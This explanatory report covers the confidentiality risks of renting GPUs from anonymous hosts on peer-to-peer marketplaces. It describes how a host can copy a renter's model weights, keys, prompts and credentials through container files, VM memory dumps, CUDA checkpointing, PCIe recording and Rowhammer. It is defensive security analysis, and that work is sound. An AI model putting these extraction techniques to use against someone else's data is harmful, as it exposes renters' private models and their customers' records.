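# Confidentiality of model weights and data on GPUs rented from anonymous hosts

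## What does a renter hand over to the owner of a rented GPU?

On a peer-to-peer GPU marketplace, private individuals and small firms rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, over the internet. Renting there is usually cheaper than renting from a large cloud company, but the customer's files and programs sit on a stranger's computer, and the owner of a computer can ordinarily read whatever is on it. This may do great harm to a customer who works with patients' records or whose product is a model that nobody else has, but it does little to one who runs a public model on public data.

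Every rental involves three parties: the host, a person or firm that owns and runs the machine; the renter, who runs a workload on it; and the marketplace, which matches the two, handles payment and normally owns none of the hardware. On Vast.ai, a marketplace with more than 10,000 listings, a new host installs the Ubuntu operating system, NVIDIA's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software, opens some network ports and sets a price. The host keeps administrator rights over the machine throughout.

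Renters learn little about who the host is. Vast.ai shows them an identification number for the host and another for the machine, according to its documentation page *Managing Instances*. When SemiAnalysis rented from one such platform for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, its rating of GPU clouds, it received a machine in Czechia and could only guess at the operator by looking up the IP address. The marketplace may know more. Under Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, which still operates but takes no new hosts, every host has to pass an identity check. By contrast, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hosts on Targon, a network run by Manifold Labs, as "anonymous and unverified" by design.

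### One rental, from offer to deletion

Suppose a renter has fine-tuned a public language model (trained it further) on private records and wants to run it on a rented RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of video memory (VRAM). The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which together make up its weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 GB, so they fit on the card.

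Choosing an offer exposes nothing to the owner, because the renter is only searching listings on the marketplace's servers. Exposure begins when the renter asks to create an instance, the rented unit of computing. Vast.ai's *Creating Instances with API* describes a request in which the renter names an image, which is a package of system files and programs, and can add a start-up script and environment variables. Environment variables are short settings that programs read when they start, and people often put passwords in them. If the image is in a private registry, the renter also supplies a login for the registry.

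The host's machine then downloads the image and starts it as a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine. A Vast.ai instance is normally a container with sole use of its GPU, according to the company's *Overview* of instances. Some hosts also offer virtual machines (VMs). A VM is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and the host runs it through a program called a hypervisor.

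The renter also hands over the model weights. Vast.ai's guide to *Data Movement* covers copying data from the renter's own computer, another instance or cloud storage. For cloud transfers, Vast.ai warns in *Cloud Sync* that it temporarily copies the renter's storage credentials onto the host's machine, with all their access rights. A renter who connects a full-access Amazon key to fetch one 16 GB file therefore exposes everything else the key can open to the host. Vast.ai recommends using a key that opens only one storage bucket, and encourages users of this feature to choose its vetted tier of hosts.

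When the model starts, the container reads the weights from disk into system memory and sends them into VRAM over PCIe, the connection between the computer's processor and its GPU. Prompts then arrive over the network, the GPU processes them, and the container sends back the answers.

After a renter stops an instance, the files stay exposed on the host's disk. The renter keeps paying for storage, while the GPU may go to another customer. The files can also remain after the contract ends, since Vast.ai may wait 48 hours or more before deleting an expired instance.

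Only destroying the instance removes its files, and Vast.ai states in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that this happens immediately. It does not remove any copy the host made earlier, and the renter has no way to check for one. The image may also remain, because hosts' machines cache images from earlier rentals to avoid downloading them again. Building weights or passwords into the image is therefore probably riskier than copying them into the instance afterwards.

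### What there is to copy

| Asset | How it reaches the host's machine | What a copy is worth to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | As a file, then in system memory and VRAM | A working model without the cost of training it |
| Training data | As files, if the renter trains on the machine | The private records themselves |
| Prompts and outputs | Over the network while the model runs | What the renter's users ask, and the answers |
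| Code | In the image and the start-up script | The renter's methods and unreleased software |
| Credentials | In environment variables, registry logins and cloud keys | Access to accounts on other computers |

In the running example, the host needs only one 16 GB file. That is 128 gigabits, which a 1 Gbit/s line can transfer in about two minutes. The host can also copy the file to a second disk in the same machine without using the network. Rentals commonly last hours or days, so the host has enough time to do either.

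The assets differ in how well a renter can recover from losing them. A renter who suspects that a host has read an API key (a password that lets one program use another company's service) can cancel and replace it. The renter cannot revoke copied weights, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model indefinitely. Prompts raise a further problem because they often belong to the renter's customers, who did not choose the host and may not know that there is one.

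### How much of it is secret

If the renter runs an open-weight model, the host gains nothing by copying the weights, because the developer has already published them. The remaining secrets are the prompts, the outputs, and any private data, code or credentials the renter puts on the machine.

The fine-tuned model in the example is partly public, because the host can download the same base model. The only private part of the weights is the difference θ_f − θ_0 between the fine-tuned weights θ_f and the base weights θ_0. This difference is often stored in a separate, much smaller file. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each of the model's large weight matrices W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + (α/r)BA. Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices and α is a fixed scaling number. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about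 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 together. A LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is typically well under a gigabyte, and the host can send it elsewhere in seconds.

Fine-tuning at home and renting the GPU only to run the finished model protects the training data a good deal, but the weights the host receives still carry traces of it. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and some details of the training method. For each document in a public collection, the attacker calculates how training on it would change the base model's weights, then picks a set of documents whose combined change points from the base weights toward the fine-tuned weights. In one test, the stolen model sorted news stories into four categories. A new model trained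 on 1,000 documents selected this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data.

This method gives the attacker a usable substitute for the private data, made up entirely of public documents. Actual records could still leak through the model's outputs. Morris and colleagues point out that language models can easily memorise small fine-tuning datasets, and a host with a private copy of the model can prompt it for as long as he likes.

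The weights can also reveal what kind of data the renter used. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned a small model 36 times on 18 datasets from five fields, including medicine and computer code. A classifier then predicted the field of datasets it had not seen before. It was right 64% of the time using the models' answers to 200 neutral prompts and 61% using their internal activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Using only statistics of the weights, it was right 42% of the time, with an error range wide enough to include chance. But a host who has the weights can also run the model and collect its answers and activations. *WARP* (2026) describes how an attacker who can sample labelled examples from the source of the data can estimate the proportion of each field in the mix.

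These facts are coarse, and for many renters they are harmless. People would already expect a hospital's model to be trained on medical text, for example. But a company quietly preparing to enter a new field might want to keep such facts secret.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (in storage, for instance on a disk), data in transit (moving over a network) and data in use (in memory while a program works on them). Ordinary encryption protects the first two well. A file on disk can stay scrambled until someone supplies the key, and SSH and HTTPS, the standard protocols for remote logins and web traffic, scramble everything sent between the renter's computer and the instance. Vast.ai uses both, according to its *Security FAQ*.

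A GPU needs the unencrypted weights to multiply a prompt by them, so the software must first decrypt them into memory, where the key must also be held. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for the US standards institute NIST, identifies this exposure as the gap in traditional cloud security. The gap is large on a rented machine, because the memory belongs to the person from whom the renter wants to keep the weights secret. Patidar and colleagues conclude for this reason that disk encryption and encrypted connections are insufficient against a malicious host.

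Encrypting files still helps. If the key was only ever in memory, the disk holds only encrypted data once the renter stops the instance, and a host who looks at it later can't read it. So Vast.ai's advice to encrypt sensitive data at rest and manage the keys elsewhere makes sense. Encryption limits exposure to the time when the model is running, though that is most of the rental for a model that serves customers around the clock.

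A virtual machine separates the renter from other customers better than a container does, but it doesn't protect the renter's data from the host either. The host's hypervisor runs the virtual machine, and Patidar and colleagues note that an ordinary hypervisor can inspect the memory of the machines it runs. Protecting data in use requires hardware made for the purpose. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects, so that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. Attestation lets the renter check remotely that the TEE is genuine and runs the expected software. The hardware produces a signed report of its configuration and loaded software, and the renter releases the decryption key only if the report passes verification. This approach is called confidential computing, and it is available for certain data-center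 GPUs.

### Who might look

Four possible adversaries are worth keeping apart, because a defence against one may do nothing about another.

Marketplaces offer the clearest protection against other renters on the same machine. A host with eight GPUs can rent them to several customers at once, and containers isolate each customer's files, processes and network traffic from the others. Vast.ai runs these containers without administrator privileges and never shares one GPU between users.

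The marketplace has considerable access, since the renter's environment variables and start-up script pass through its systems. In the modes that give the renter a command line or a notebook, Vast.ai also replaces the program that the image would normally run first with its own, and some connection types route traffic through Vast.ai's servers. A dishonest or hacked marketplace could do real damage. But it is one identifiable company, and the renter has a contract with it. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement*, for example, is between the customer and Vast.ai.

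To attack through software, a host needs only the administrator account that comes with owning the machine. This is the cheapest attack, and the host can carry it out from another country. Vast.ai acknowledges in *Managing Instances* that "Hosts can technically access files on their machines".

A host with physical access can also remove the disks or fit an interposer, a device between the processor and its memory that records the signals passing between them. These attacks require equipment and skill, and they are unnecessary against an ordinary container, which the host can read with software. They matter once a TEE has blocked that route.

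The host is the main concern in both forms. The container that keeps other renters out is part of the host's own operating system, so it cannot keep the host out. The renter also knows less about the host than about any other party. Vast.ai argues that hosts have limited incentive to look, since trusted status takes time to earn, misuse would damage their reputation, and finding and exploiting a valuable dataset takes effort. The last point has some merit, since a host who searched every rental would presumably find many public models and little else. The argument from reputation seems weaker, because it depends on someone noticing the misuse, and a renter would see no sign that a host had spent two minutes copying a file. Vast.ai also reports six years without a major incident, which is decent evidence about conspicuous misuse but poor evidence about copying that nobody would notice.

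*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a network in which owners of idle GPUs answer prompts for strangers. The paper assumes that the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts it receives. The network therefore sends a job to an outside machine only if the customer has explicitly agreed. Sensitive jobs stay on hardware that the customer trusts or that the network's operator runs, so the design doesn't rely on incentives to protect them.

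## How can a host read a renter's files and system memory?

A container shares the host's kernel, which isolates the container's processes using two features. Namespaces limit what a process can find by giving each container its own list of processes, network connections and directory tree. Control groups (cgroups) limit how much memory, processor time and disk bandwidth a container can use, which stops one customer from using up the whole machine. Of the two, only namespaces matter for secrecy. Docker, whose software runs Vast.ai's containers, explains in its security documentation that cgroups do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

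### Why isolation works in one direction

Process namespaces form a tree, with the machine's own namespace at the root and the containers below it. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process is visible in its own namespace and in every namespace above it, but it cannot see processes in the namespaces above its own. A program that the renter knows as process 1 might appear as process 48,213 in the host's list. The host can use that number to freeze or kill the program, and the program cannot prevent this. Processes can also move down the tree but never up, so the host can start a program inside the renter's container, but the renter cannot start one outside it.

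Docker's other defences also mostly protect the host. An administrator inside a container has far fewer rights than the machine's administrator, and Docker can map the container's administrator to an ordinary user outside. This makes it harder for a malicious renter to break out and damage the host's system. On a rented machine, the host controls Docker's background service, which normally runs with full administrator rights and which Docker warns only trusted users should control.

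Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* lists several isolation mechanisms that protect clients from one another. Asked about protection from providers, the company replies that their security "varies significantly" and that individual hosts may have less formal measures than data centers. This describes how carefully providers guard their equipment, but it doesn't name any mechanism that would stop them from looking at a client's data. *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (Team Vast, 2025) calls each container "separate from the host system". Software inside the container does have a restricted view of the host, but the host can still see into the container.

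Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* invites researchers to report flaws in its default Docker and virtual-machine isolation, as well as ways for one tenant to break out. A host doesn't need such a flaw to read a renter's container, because Linux gives the machine's administrator access by design.

### Files, image layers and settings

A container's files look like a complete disk to the renter, but they are stored as ordinary files in a few directories on the host's machine. According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, each layer of the image has its own read-only directory, the container gets one writable directory on top, and Linux merges them into a single view. Newer versions of Docker use a different storage system by default, though it still relies on OverlayFS.

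In the running example, the renter copies 16 GB of fine-tuned weights into the container after it starts, which puts them in the writable directory. The host can open that directory and copy the weights like any other file on the machine, without entering the container or stopping the model.

A file that came with the image stays in its image layer even after the renter deletes it, because OverlayFS only adds a marker that hides the file from the container. If a start-up script reads a password from such a file and then deletes the file, the renter's own programs can no longer see the password, but the host still can. When the renter changes a file from the image, OverlayFS first copies it into the writable directory and then changes the copy. Encrypting a file "in place" may therefore leave the readable original in the layer below.

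Linux keeps environment variables with each running process, and they can also be stored on disk. *docs,procfs* (Nakryiko, 2025), written for the kernel's documentation, states that reading another process's variables requires either the privilege for inspecting other programs or a weaker one meant for performance monitoring. The machine's administrator normally has both. On Vast.ai, the variables are also written to a file inside each virtual machine, according to the company's page on *virtual machines*.

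Logs are an easily overlooked way for a host to read a renter's data. Docker notes that it or an outside service typically manages a container's logs. A program's printed output may therefore be stored outside the container's directory tree, in Docker's records on the host's disk. If the renter's model server prints each request for debugging, the host can read customers' prompts there. The renter can at least prevent this by turning that logging off.

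### Process memory and decrypted traffic

The Linux manual page *proc_pid_mem(5)* explains that Linux also presents the memory of every running process as a file. Opening that file requires passing a stricter permission check than reading environment variables does, and the monitoring privilege is not enough to pass it. An administrator normally passes this check too, and a host who fails it could install a kernel that omits the check.

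Access to system memory matters most for data that never reaches the disk in readable form. A program that decrypts the weights as it loads them still puts the decrypted numbers in system memory, though it may release that memory once the weights are in VRAM. Linux also caches recently read files in spare memory, so a readable copy of an ordinary file can remain there for hours.

Encrypting network traffic doesn't stop a host who can read the instance's memory from seeing prompts and answers. The server program on the instance must decrypt each prompt before the model can process it. From then on the prompt is plain text in the program's memory, and so is the answer until the server encrypts it. Adding a private network or a second layer of encryption doesn't help if that layer also ends on the rented machine.

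A host can copy a connection's temporary keys from memory and use them to decrypt its network traffic. If the renter's server handles HTTPS itself, the private key for the website's certificate is also on the machine. That key can let someone impersonate the server, possibly long after the rental ends, though in modern HTTPS it can't decrypt recorded traffic on its own.

### What changes in a virtual machine

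Hosts on Vast.ai can choose to offer VMs, which run on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, according to the company's guide *VMs*. The host must turn on several hardware settings, including one that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach. Renters can run Docker and program-analysis tools inside a VM, but VMs take longer to start and renters have fewer machines to choose from.

A VM makes the renter's files and memory less convenient for the host to read. The renter's processes no longer appear individually in the host's process list, and the renter's files are inside a virtual disk. The host's administrator account has no login on the renter's system.

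The VM's memory, however, still belongs to the host. According to the KVM documentation committed by Kivity, the hypervisor program supplies a VM's memory from its own, and can even use an ordinary file for this. The host can copy this memory to a file with a standard troubleshooting tool, described in Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core*. The tool also works when the VM controls a physical device directly, as it would with a rented GPU. By default, the VM pauses during the copy and then resumes, according to IBM's *The virsh dump command*. Red Hat's *Creating virsh Dump Files* lists an option that avoids the pause, so a renter watching for interruptions might not notice the copy.

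Security researchers have studied this kind of access for a long time, mostly as a defence. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, wanted to place an intrusion detector where malware could not attack it, so they moved it out of the VM and into the hypervisor's side. Their design relies on three properties:

- *Isolation*: software in the VM cannot read or change the hypervisor.
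- *Inspection*: the hypervisor can read all of the VM's processor state, memory and storage.
- *Interposition*: the hypervisor can step in when the VM performs certain operations.

These properties work very well for catching malware. On a rented machine, they let the host observe the renter in the same way, using a system that the renter can neither inspect nor disable.

The host's main obstacle is interpreting the copied memory. A copy contains billions of unlabelled bytes, because the tables that record which program owns which part are themselves data structures inside the VM's kernel. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. Forensic tools narrow it with descriptions of how each kernel version arranges its data. The gap is probably smaller still for model weights, because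 they fill gigabytes, common file formats begin with a readable list of their contents, and a host who recognises the public base model knows the size and order of its matrices.

A host can also find secrets as small as an encryption key. McLaren, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Decrypting Live SSH Traffic in Virtual Environments*, recovered file transfers between two VMs by reading memory from outside. An encryption key looks random and stays the same throughout a session, so their program kept stretches of memory that looked random and did not change between two captures. Some encryption modes also use a counter that grows by a known amount with each packet, so the program searched for that too. It then tried the candidates on recorded traffic until a packet decrypted to a valid length.

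The method worked in every experiment and recovered login details, file names and file contents. For an Ubuntu server, capturing the memory took 0.3 seconds, finding about 320 candidate keys took 6 seconds, and testing them took 37 seconds. When the researchers already knew how the SSH program arranged its memory, the analysis took about one second. All this ran on an old desktop computer with 3 GB of memory.

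Later methods were faster. Fellicious and colleagues describe one that pauses the VM twice per session and delays the connection by about 50 milliseconds on average. These experiments used known software such as OpenSSH and PuTTY, and an unusual program could take much more work to attack. But most renters use well-known software, often from the marketplace's own templates.

Hiding the keys better offers only weak protection. McLaren and colleagues estimated that moving a key around in memory would delay their program by less than half a second, though splitting the key into pieces might delay it longer. They considered it more effective for the processor to encrypt the VM's memory. Ordinary VMs lack this encryption, and *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (Morbitzer, 2019) showed that an early AMD version could be broken.

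### Following a disk key

Suppose the renter with the 8-billion-parameter model follows Vast.ai's advice on data at rest by encrypting the weights at home and uploading only the encrypted version.

LUKS, the usual disk encryption scheme on Linux, has several user keys and one master key, according to the FAQ for cryptsetup, its standard tool. The master key encrypts the disk, and a user's passphrase only unlocks the master key. A normal container lacks the privileges to open a LUKS volume, so the renter would use a VM or a program that decrypts individual files, and the order of events is the same in both cases.

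| Stage | Where the key is | Where readable weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | On the renter's own computer | Nowhere on the host's machine |
| Unlocking | In the rented machine's system memory | Nowhere yet |
| Loading | In system memory | In system memory, then VRAM |
| Answering prompts | In system memory, unless the renter locks the volume again | In VRAM, and perhaps still in system memory |
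| Stopped | On the renter's computer, plus any copy the host took | Only in copies the host took |

The key to an encrypted disk must be in memory before any weights can load from it, so encryption protects the data on a stolen, resold or recycled disk but not in a running session. The host can decrypt the whole volume by finding that key, which is typically 32 or 64 bytes long, without having to find 16 GB of weights in memory.

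The master key to an encrypted volume can be easy to get. In a thread on the mailing list for Linux disk encryption, Nichols and others discuss how an administrator can display it with an ordinary tool while the volume is open, without knowing the passphrase. In a VM, that administrator is the renter's, so the host would instead search the VM's memory from outside. Changing the passphrase afterwards doesn't help, because the master key stays the same. The renter would have to re-encrypt the whole volume under a new master key, and that wouldn't protect copies of the old volume.

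A second thread, *Retrieve the Passphrase from RAM Memory*, adds that Linux doesn't store the passphrase, and that nobody can work it out from the master key. A host who obtains the master key therefore can't use it to learn a passphrase that the renter reuses elsewhere. But if the renter types the passphrase into the rented machine, the host can read it as it arrives.

The renter can shorten the time the key spends in memory by closing the encrypted volume once the weights are in VRAM, since the running model may no longer need it. Closing the volume properly makes Linux wipe the key, as Milan Broz explains in Smith and Broz (2022). If the disk delivers 2 GB a second, 16 GB of weights load in eight seconds, so the key might be in memory for well under a minute. A host who looked an hour later wouldn't find it, but a script that waits for the volume to open could still copy it. The weights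 also stay in VRAM for as long as the model runs.

Keeping keys on an external server, as Vast.ai also advises, has a similar limit. The instance must authenticate to the server, usually with a password or token, and the host can copy these credentials and use them to request the key. The server can still record each request, refuse requests from unexpected addresses and stop issuing keys when the rental ends. But it cannot distinguish the renter's program from a host who controls that program unless the hardware can provide proof of what is running.

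### What remains after deletion

In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai promises to destroy data immediately but doesn't describe how. The method matters because deleting a file usually just removes its entry from the file system's index and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until something else overwrites them, which might take minutes on a busy disk but could take months on a large, half-empty one. Until then, recovery software may be able to find the file.

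Solid-state drives behave less predictably. Linux can send the drive a list of free blocks, and many drives then stop returning the old contents, but when this happens depends on the drive and on settings that the host controls. Overwriting a file before deleting it does not reliably erase the data, because these drives spread wear by writing new data to different cells and erasing the old ones later. Someone would probably need special equipment to read the old cells, so this is a minor risk for most renters.

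Copies elsewhere are a larger problem. According to Docker, volumes, which are storage areas outside the container's own layers, can keep data even when no running container uses them. If the renter's files were on a volume, someone has to delete that volume separately. Snapshots are worse because they are meant to restore an earlier state. According to Red Hat's *Managing Snapshots*, a VM snapshot can save the machine's disk, memory and device state together. libvirt's *APIs for managing live snapshots* describes a type that stores the memory contents in the disk-image file. If the renter's encrypted volume was open when the host took such a snapshot, the file contains both the encrypted data and its key.

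A host can keep copies of a renter's files without bad intentions. A careful host might back up the whole machine every night, including whatever renters had stored there. The host might then delete the instance the next morning but forget the backup, which could remain on another disk for years.

Deleting the instance also ends the renter's access, and even a full search of the machine's disk could not rule out a copy somewhere else.

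Encryption protects weights left behind on a disk, including in old backups, as long as only encrypted weights are ever written there. A program that decrypts the weights into a temporary file on an unencrypted disk leaves a readable copy, and a program that saves a new version of the model during training may do the same. The host's system can also move the contents of memory to disk when memory runs short (swapping), and the renter can't control whether the host encrypts that space.

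## What can be read from the GPU, and why do gaming cards offer no protection?

Even if a renter encrypts the disk, closes the volume after loading the weights and wipes the key, a complete, readable copy of the weights remains in VRAM.

### How the weights get into VRAM

Once the renter's program has loaded the fine-tuned model's 16 GB of weights into system memory, it has NVIDIA's driver copy them to the RTX 4090. The driver sends them over PCIe, which can carry about 32 GB a second to this card, but loading a model is usually slower. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) measured a peak of 6 GB a second over an equally fast connection. At that rate, the weights would cross in just under three seconds.

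Model weights and data have to be in plaintext when the GPU uses them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, makes this point about any code or data that a GPU processes. In principle, a card could keep its memory encrypted and decrypt each number as it reads it, as some server processors do with system memory, but the volume of data makes this difficult. To produce a single token (a word or part of one), the GPU reads nearly all the weights, and an RTX 4090 can read 16 GB of weights about 60 times a second. Jain and colleagues consider the overhead of decrypting that much data prohibitive. Even an H100 in confidential computing mode leaves its memory unencrypted and instead restricts who can read it.

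VRAM also holds intermediate results for the prompts the model is processing, so a copy of it exposes more than the weights. Moving the work to the GPU doesn't clear the prompts out of system memory either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that ran partly on a GPU. The researchers put sixteen recognisable strings into prompts and searched a snapshot of system memory. They found nine of the strings immediately after a request, and could recover all sixteen after two more requests to the same server program.

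### The host's routes into VRAM

The part of NVIDIA's driver that allocates GPU memory and normally stops one program from reading another's VRAM runs in the machine's kernel. In a container rental, that is the host's kernel, so the host administers this protection.

NVIDIA supplies a tool that can copy a program's VRAM. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* introduces a command that pauses a program on the GPU so that an operator can save its state, move it or let a more urgent job run. The operator gives the command the program's process ID. The driver then blocks new GPU calls from that process, waits for its current work to finish, copies its VRAM into system memory and releases the GPU. Running the command again restores the program to the GPU. While the program is paused, the host can read the weights from system memory like any other data there.

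The tool works with driver version 550 and later. In version 550 it handled one process at a time and failed on programs that used certain kinds of shared memory, so it would not have worked on every model server. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, newer drivers can map the other process's GPU memory onto the GPUs of the program that requests the copy, which can then save the contents anywhere. *CRIUgpu* (2025) combines GPU and processor snapshots for whole containers and reports that this works efficiently even for large language models.

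Copying 16 GB out and back would probably take several seconds, and the model would not respond during that time. A renter might notice the pause, but a delay that short from a server on another continent would not alarm many people.

This command is less useful against a virtual machine, where the renter's own driver normally controls the card and the host cannot refer to the renter's processes by number. The host can still access the card over PCIe. The processor reads from a PCIe device through windows, which are ranges of memory addresses that correspond to parts of the device. Gu and colleagues explain that, outside confidential computing mode, administrators on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through these windows. They scanned a 16 MB window to the registers of an H100 in about 4.2 million reads. Nearly 8% of the reads returned non-zero values,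 compared with 0.02% after they turned on confidential computing mode.

A host who rents out containers could also alter the driver. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's kernel part, and Gu and colleagues added code to it to trace what the driver did. A host could add code that saves a copy of everything a renter's program sends to the card.

### Is this realistic for an ordinary host?

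The raw contents of VRAM are unlabelled numbers, and an owner of a few gaming PCs might not know how to turn them back into a model. Jain and colleagues tested how hard this is for an attacker who has only the raw contents. They used a modified NVIDIA driver and idle PCIe capacity to copy the memory of an L40S, a server card of the same generation as the RTX 4090, without interrupting the model.

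Copying 48 GB of memory took about 45 seconds, but the researchers then had to put the pages in order. A program sees its memory as one continuous run of addresses, while the driver can place the underlying 2 MB pages anywhere on the card. In practice, it mostly keeps them together. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 91% of the address ranges lay on physically adjacent pages. The researchers joined adjacent pages into segments and tried different orders of the segments until the resulting model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. This assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct pair of input and output. A host can easily get both if the model is a fine-tune of a public one.

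The 16 GB model in the running example is larger than anything they rebuilt, but a marketplace host has an easier task than their attacker did. In a container rental, the host's driver manages the map from addresses to pages, so the host can look up the order of the pages. In a virtual machine, the host could probably sort the pages by comparing them with the published base model, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

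Jain and colleagues also propose a defence that shuffles the pages so thoroughly that only about 2% of the ranges remain adjacent. With this defence, reconstruction did not succeed within the same eight hours, even for models of 64 MB. But they designed it for renters who trust the operating system under their model, and they state that an attacker who can read the page map defeats any such scheme. It would therefore do little against the owner of a container host.

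An ordinary host can realistically read GPU memory when the renter uses a container, because it takes a documented command and an administrator account. Virtual machines make this harder. The host has to read the card through its PCIe windows, which takes low-level programming that most owners of gaming PCs have never done, although one capable person could write a program for the others. In most rentals, the host doesn't need to read GPU memory at all, because the same weights are in a file on the host's disk. GPU memory becomes the host's best target only when the renter has been careful with everything else.

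### Recording the traffic to the GPU

Researchers have also reconstructed neural networks from the signals that pass between a processor, a GPU and their memory. These experiments are several years old and used small models, but they show what a host could learn without running any software on the machine.

In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) tried to recover a network's architecture, meaning the type, size and order of its layers. They assumed an attacker who could see which memory addresses a GPU used, when, and how much data moved, but not the data itself. They used NVIDIA's profiling software on a K40, an old server GPU, to produce the information a physical probe would have collected.

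Different layers can leave similar traces, and the researchers misidentified about 30% of GPU operations when they looked at each one alone. So they borrowed a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. They generated 8,500 random networks, trained their program on 80% of them, and tested it on well-known image classifiers. The error rate was the number of corrections needed in the predicted list of layers, divided by the length of the true list. It ranged from 0.017 for VGG19 to 0.132 for the much more complex NASNet.

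This did not recover any weights, but it helped the researchers attack a ResNet18 classifier with subtly altered images. These produced the chosen wrong answer 75.9% of the time when the researchers had developed the attack on the recovered architecture, and at most 25.5% of the time when they had used unrelated architectures. Encrypting the data would not stop the method, because it does not rely on reading the data. However, it reveals almost nothing if the renter's model has a published architecture.

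Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) also recovered the weights in *Hermes Attack*, using real hardware. They connected a commercial PCIe analyser, which records everything that crosses the link, to machines with gaming cards (a GT 730, a GTX 1080 Ti and an RTX 2080 Ti). They assumed the attacker was a company that had licensed a private model and had the machine on its premises, which puts it in much the same position as a marketplace host.

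The researchers first ran known models to build a database of NVIDIA's undocumented commands, including which GPU programs belonged to which type of layer. Then they recorded an unknown model while it classified a single image. Of the millions of packets they captured, only 1% to 2% were useful. They put these back in order, used the database to identify the layers, and read the weights directly from the packets.

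They did this for three image classifiers, and each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. Every copy had the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images: 98.25% for a network that classifies handwritten digits, 93.59% for a VGG model and 91.45% for a ResNet.

Size was the main obstacle. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and loading a 500 MB model slightly exceeded that because of the extra information that travels with the weights. A 16 GB language model would need a far larger recorder, or many partial recordings joined together, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. The attacker would also have to record at the right time, since a language model's weights normally cross PCIe only once, when the model loads. A host running an ordinary container has much easier options. The experiment matters more as a warning about gaming cards, because it shows that securing the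 processor's side achieves little if the link to the GPU is unencrypted.

### What other renters can learn

Another customer has neither the host's administrator account nor access to the hardware, so they have to exploit faults in the isolation between users. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), an early example with language models, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that one program could recover another's chatbot responses from data left in a GPU's local memory.

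Several attacks published in 2026 go further, and the most serious use Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. NVIDIA's driver keeps the page tables, which record the memory that each program may use, in VRAM. The attacking program gets the driver to place one of its page tables on a vulnerable row, then flips a bit so that an entry points to another of its page tables. The program can then rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything in VRAM. *GPUBreach* extracted encryption keys and language-model weights from other users' programs this way.

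They then used the GPU to corrupt the driver's data in system memory and gained full administrator rights over the machine. That step exploits memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver, according to one researcher's statement in The Hacker News (2026). On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, which never shares one GPU between customers, a malicious renter of one card in an eight-GPU machine could still gain the host's access to the other seven customers' containers if the attack worked there.

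Error correction would make the attack harder, but it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards. They demonstrated the attack only on the A6000 and did not test cards that NVIDIA's virtualisation features had divided between customers. NVIDIA's notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several generations, from Ampere to Blackwell. The Hacker News reports two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to Tom's Hardware, GDDRHammer also steers page tables into unprotected parts of memory and produces 129 bit flips per memory bank.

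Other attacks from 2026 measure only timing and leak much less. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a processor and a GPU. An operator can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the counters that determine when data moves into GPU memory, and customers in containers share the driver that moves it. The researchers timed these moves from another partition and could tell which language model a neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA told them it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse.

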